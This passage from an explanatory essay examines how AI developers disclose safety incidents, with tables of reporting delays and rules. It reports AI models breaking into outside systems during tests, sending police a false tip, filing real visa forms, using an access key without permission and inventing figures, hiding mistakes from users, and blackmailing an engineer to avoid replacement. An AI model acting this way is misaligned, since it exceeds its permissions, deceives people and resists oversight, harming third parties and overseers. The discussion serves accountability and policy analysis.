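Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been frank, because its car had dragged an injured woman. But another driver had caused the original collision, and regulators might have forgiven Cruise if it had told them everything. After the meetings, they had reason to doubt whatever it said. Frankness might not have saved the business either, since General Motors also blamed its cost and growing competition.

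Cruise also had almost no chance of keeping the secret, since there was a victim, a rescue crew and a recording. Many AI incidents have no such witnesses.

### How long AI incidents stayed unknown

The delay before the public hears of an incident is the time the developer takes to notice it plus the time the developer then takes to tell anyone. The table shows each separately for five incidents.

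| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents shared files on public websites | April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
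| OpenAI's AI gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | By August 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude sent police a false tip | July 2026 | Late September 2026 | Early October 2026 |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in September. A few weeks may be a reasonable time to establish the facts, but a government can't check its systems for damage until it knows about the access.

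Anthropic's first disclosure came on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. The company found these cases by searching its own records and urged other developers to do the same.

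Anthropic's own search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch, SecurityWeek reports. The company found the January break-in in that batch in August, while gathering material for METR, the evaluator that was investigating the incidents.

Anthropic published another report in October, on what it called unintended actions. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form about a murder case, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description in the area". Police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

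*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case from the same report. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Claude models submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

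Anthropic called the effects of these actions minimal and did not name the government sites. The police department and the State Department supplied some of the details. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal tests, which should prevent both similar incidents and embarrassing reports about them.

A government tester can also be a source of bad news. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the *Financial Times* revealed in September that Anthropic had released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the institute. Anthropic may have had reasons other than avoiding bad publicity, but keeping a model from an outside tester lowers q regardless. The day after the newspaper's report, Anthropic announced its agreement with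 METR.

### OpenAI's faster incident reports

OpenAI changed its policy after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept to itself. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, a safety research group, reported that OpenAI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's editing history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

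The rules appeared on 16 September, along with reports on six incidents. OpenAI discovered the incidents between 16 April and 9 August, according to Financial Express. Three had gone unreported for 114 days, and one for longer. In one incident, a model looking for earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures, and invented some. In another, models wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from the user.

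Under the new rules, any employee can flag a possible incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and publish. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It may publish before fixing the problem. If OpenAI had met the longer target for the incident it found on 16 April, the public would have known by early May.

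Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify another organisation, have no deadline, so the incidents most likely to damage its reputation can also wait the longest. A slow investigation can be sensible, because a hasty report may be wrong or reveal a weakness that others can exploit. OpenAI could still announce within 12 days that it was investigating a case and give the findings later.

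The rules also leave OpenAI to judge its own incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI plans to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. Until it does, outsiders have to trust the discovery date in a published report to judge whether the report was prompt, and they cannot count the cases that OpenAI decided not to publish.

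### Do open companies look worse than silent ones?

A developer that looks hard for faults and publishes them will probably get more bad headlines than one that doesn't look. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, was told that an engineer would replace it. It often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Many headlines presented this as a fault unique to Claude. A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. Few people would have known that rival models did this if Anthropic hadn't tested them.

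Counting published incidents can therefore make the developer with fewer incidents look worse. Suppose one developer searches all its transcripts and reports ten incidents, while another of the same size searches a tenth of its transcripts and reports two. If the transcripts it searched are typical, the second developer has had about 20. Readers could compare developers more fairly if each report stated how many transcripts the company had searched and how. OpenAI warns readers not to treat its six reports as evidence of how often its models misbehave, but without such figures readers have little other evidence.

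Openness can also increase legal costs. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to 80 incidents. If the state drew many of them from OpenAI's own reports, other companies' lawyers will probably advise them to write less down.

Openness doesn't seem to have hurt developers badly so far. Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins and the false police tip before it listed its shares in November, and demand was still strong, though some buyers may have disliked the incidents and bought anyway. Regulators and business customers may even trust a developer more if it finds its own faults before they do.

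### Are safety warnings advertising?

Some critics suspect that developers publicise dangers to impress people, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 probably became much better known than it would have after an ordinary release.

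A related complaint is that warnings help large developers get rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get such rules. Anthropic rejected the charge and pointed out that the California law it supported exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements.

The suspicion that developers disclose risks for publicity is more plausible for some announcements than others. By restricting Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic signaled to security departments that the model was worth paying for. Reporting that Claude submitted the wrong form to the State Department does not advertise the model, nor does admitting that the company's review missed a batch of transcripts. A developer interested only in publicity would publish many warnings about what its models can do and very few about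 its failures to control them.

A warning can also be both sincere and good for business. Finding out how much sincerity matters would require cases where it conflicts with business interest, such as when a developer discovers a serious danger in a model it is already selling and publishing the danger would reduce sales.

### Reasons to withhold safety research

Some secrecy protects the public. A paper that explains how to get round a model's safeguards also helps people who want to misuse the model, so a developer may sensibly fix the weakness before publishing. Published tests can end up in later models' training data, which makes the tests easier for those models to recognise. Detailed results can also reveal training methods to competitors.

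These reasons justify delaying a paper or leaving out some details, but they rarely justify hiding that a problem exists. A developer could report that one of its models deceived its monitors without explaining how. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or itself, since publishing it may harm both.

Meta's experience with social media research suggests that companies may restrict research that could be used against them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of the company, then called Facebook, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers, and politicians and plaintiffs used them against the company. In 2025 current and former Meta staff told the US Congress that the company had responded by having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly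 180 studies on such subjects since 2022. If the staff were right, the leak made Meta's earlier research public but also led the company to learn less about later harm.

### Who must report, and to whom

Governments can make silence riskier by requiring companies to report. Several such requirements existed by December 2026, but they covered different companies and kinds of harm.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline after discovery | What becomes public |
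|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Nothing automatically |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |
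| White House demands | Developers of advanced models | Immediately, with no number of days set | No set procedure |

The EU's duty to report serious incidents comes from the AI Act, and the Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can comply. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

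California counts an incident as critical if, for example, a loss of control over a model injures or kills someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the wiki episode fell short of the EU's threshold.

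Less prominent companies may escape all these duties. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for reporting that also covers freely available models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models running on ordinary local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads between devices) and change its strategy as it spread.

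The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or learns enough to recognise one. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can therefore search its transcripts less often, unless the law also sets how thoroughly it must search.

#### What the White House has asked for

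No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

The White House has made demands of developers without legislation. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer reports. It called reporting a national security duty but set out no compliance checks or penalties, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September does not require them to notify regulators. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month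 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

Federal agencies have also published voluntary advice that covers far more than the state laws do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses and for logs that nobody can secretly alter, which would make it easier to tell afterwards if a company had failed to look for incidents.

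#### Secret reports and small fines

Most of these reports stay confidential, so a developer can lose the trust of officials without losing customers. Confidentiality may make companies more candid. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. But customers who never see the reports can't reward the more careful developer, and other developers learn nothing from an incident unless officials pass on the lesson.

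The Trump administration has considered a similar exchange. According to the Egyptian newspaper *Shorouk*, Bloomberg reported in November that the task force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the relief is for companies that suffer such attacks. If Geller is right, it would give developers no new reason to report attacks by their own agents.

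Fines for staying silent are small compared with the value of the trust a company could lose. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for OpenAI if it earns the $35 billion it forecast for 2026. In this section's example, hiding an incident would save a company $15 billion on average, half of the $30 billion at stake. The larger threat is that a company that hides an incident has broken a legal duty as well as embarrassed itself. Cruise's two federal settlements came to only $2 million, but it had lost its permits within weeks of misleading the regulators who could revoke them.
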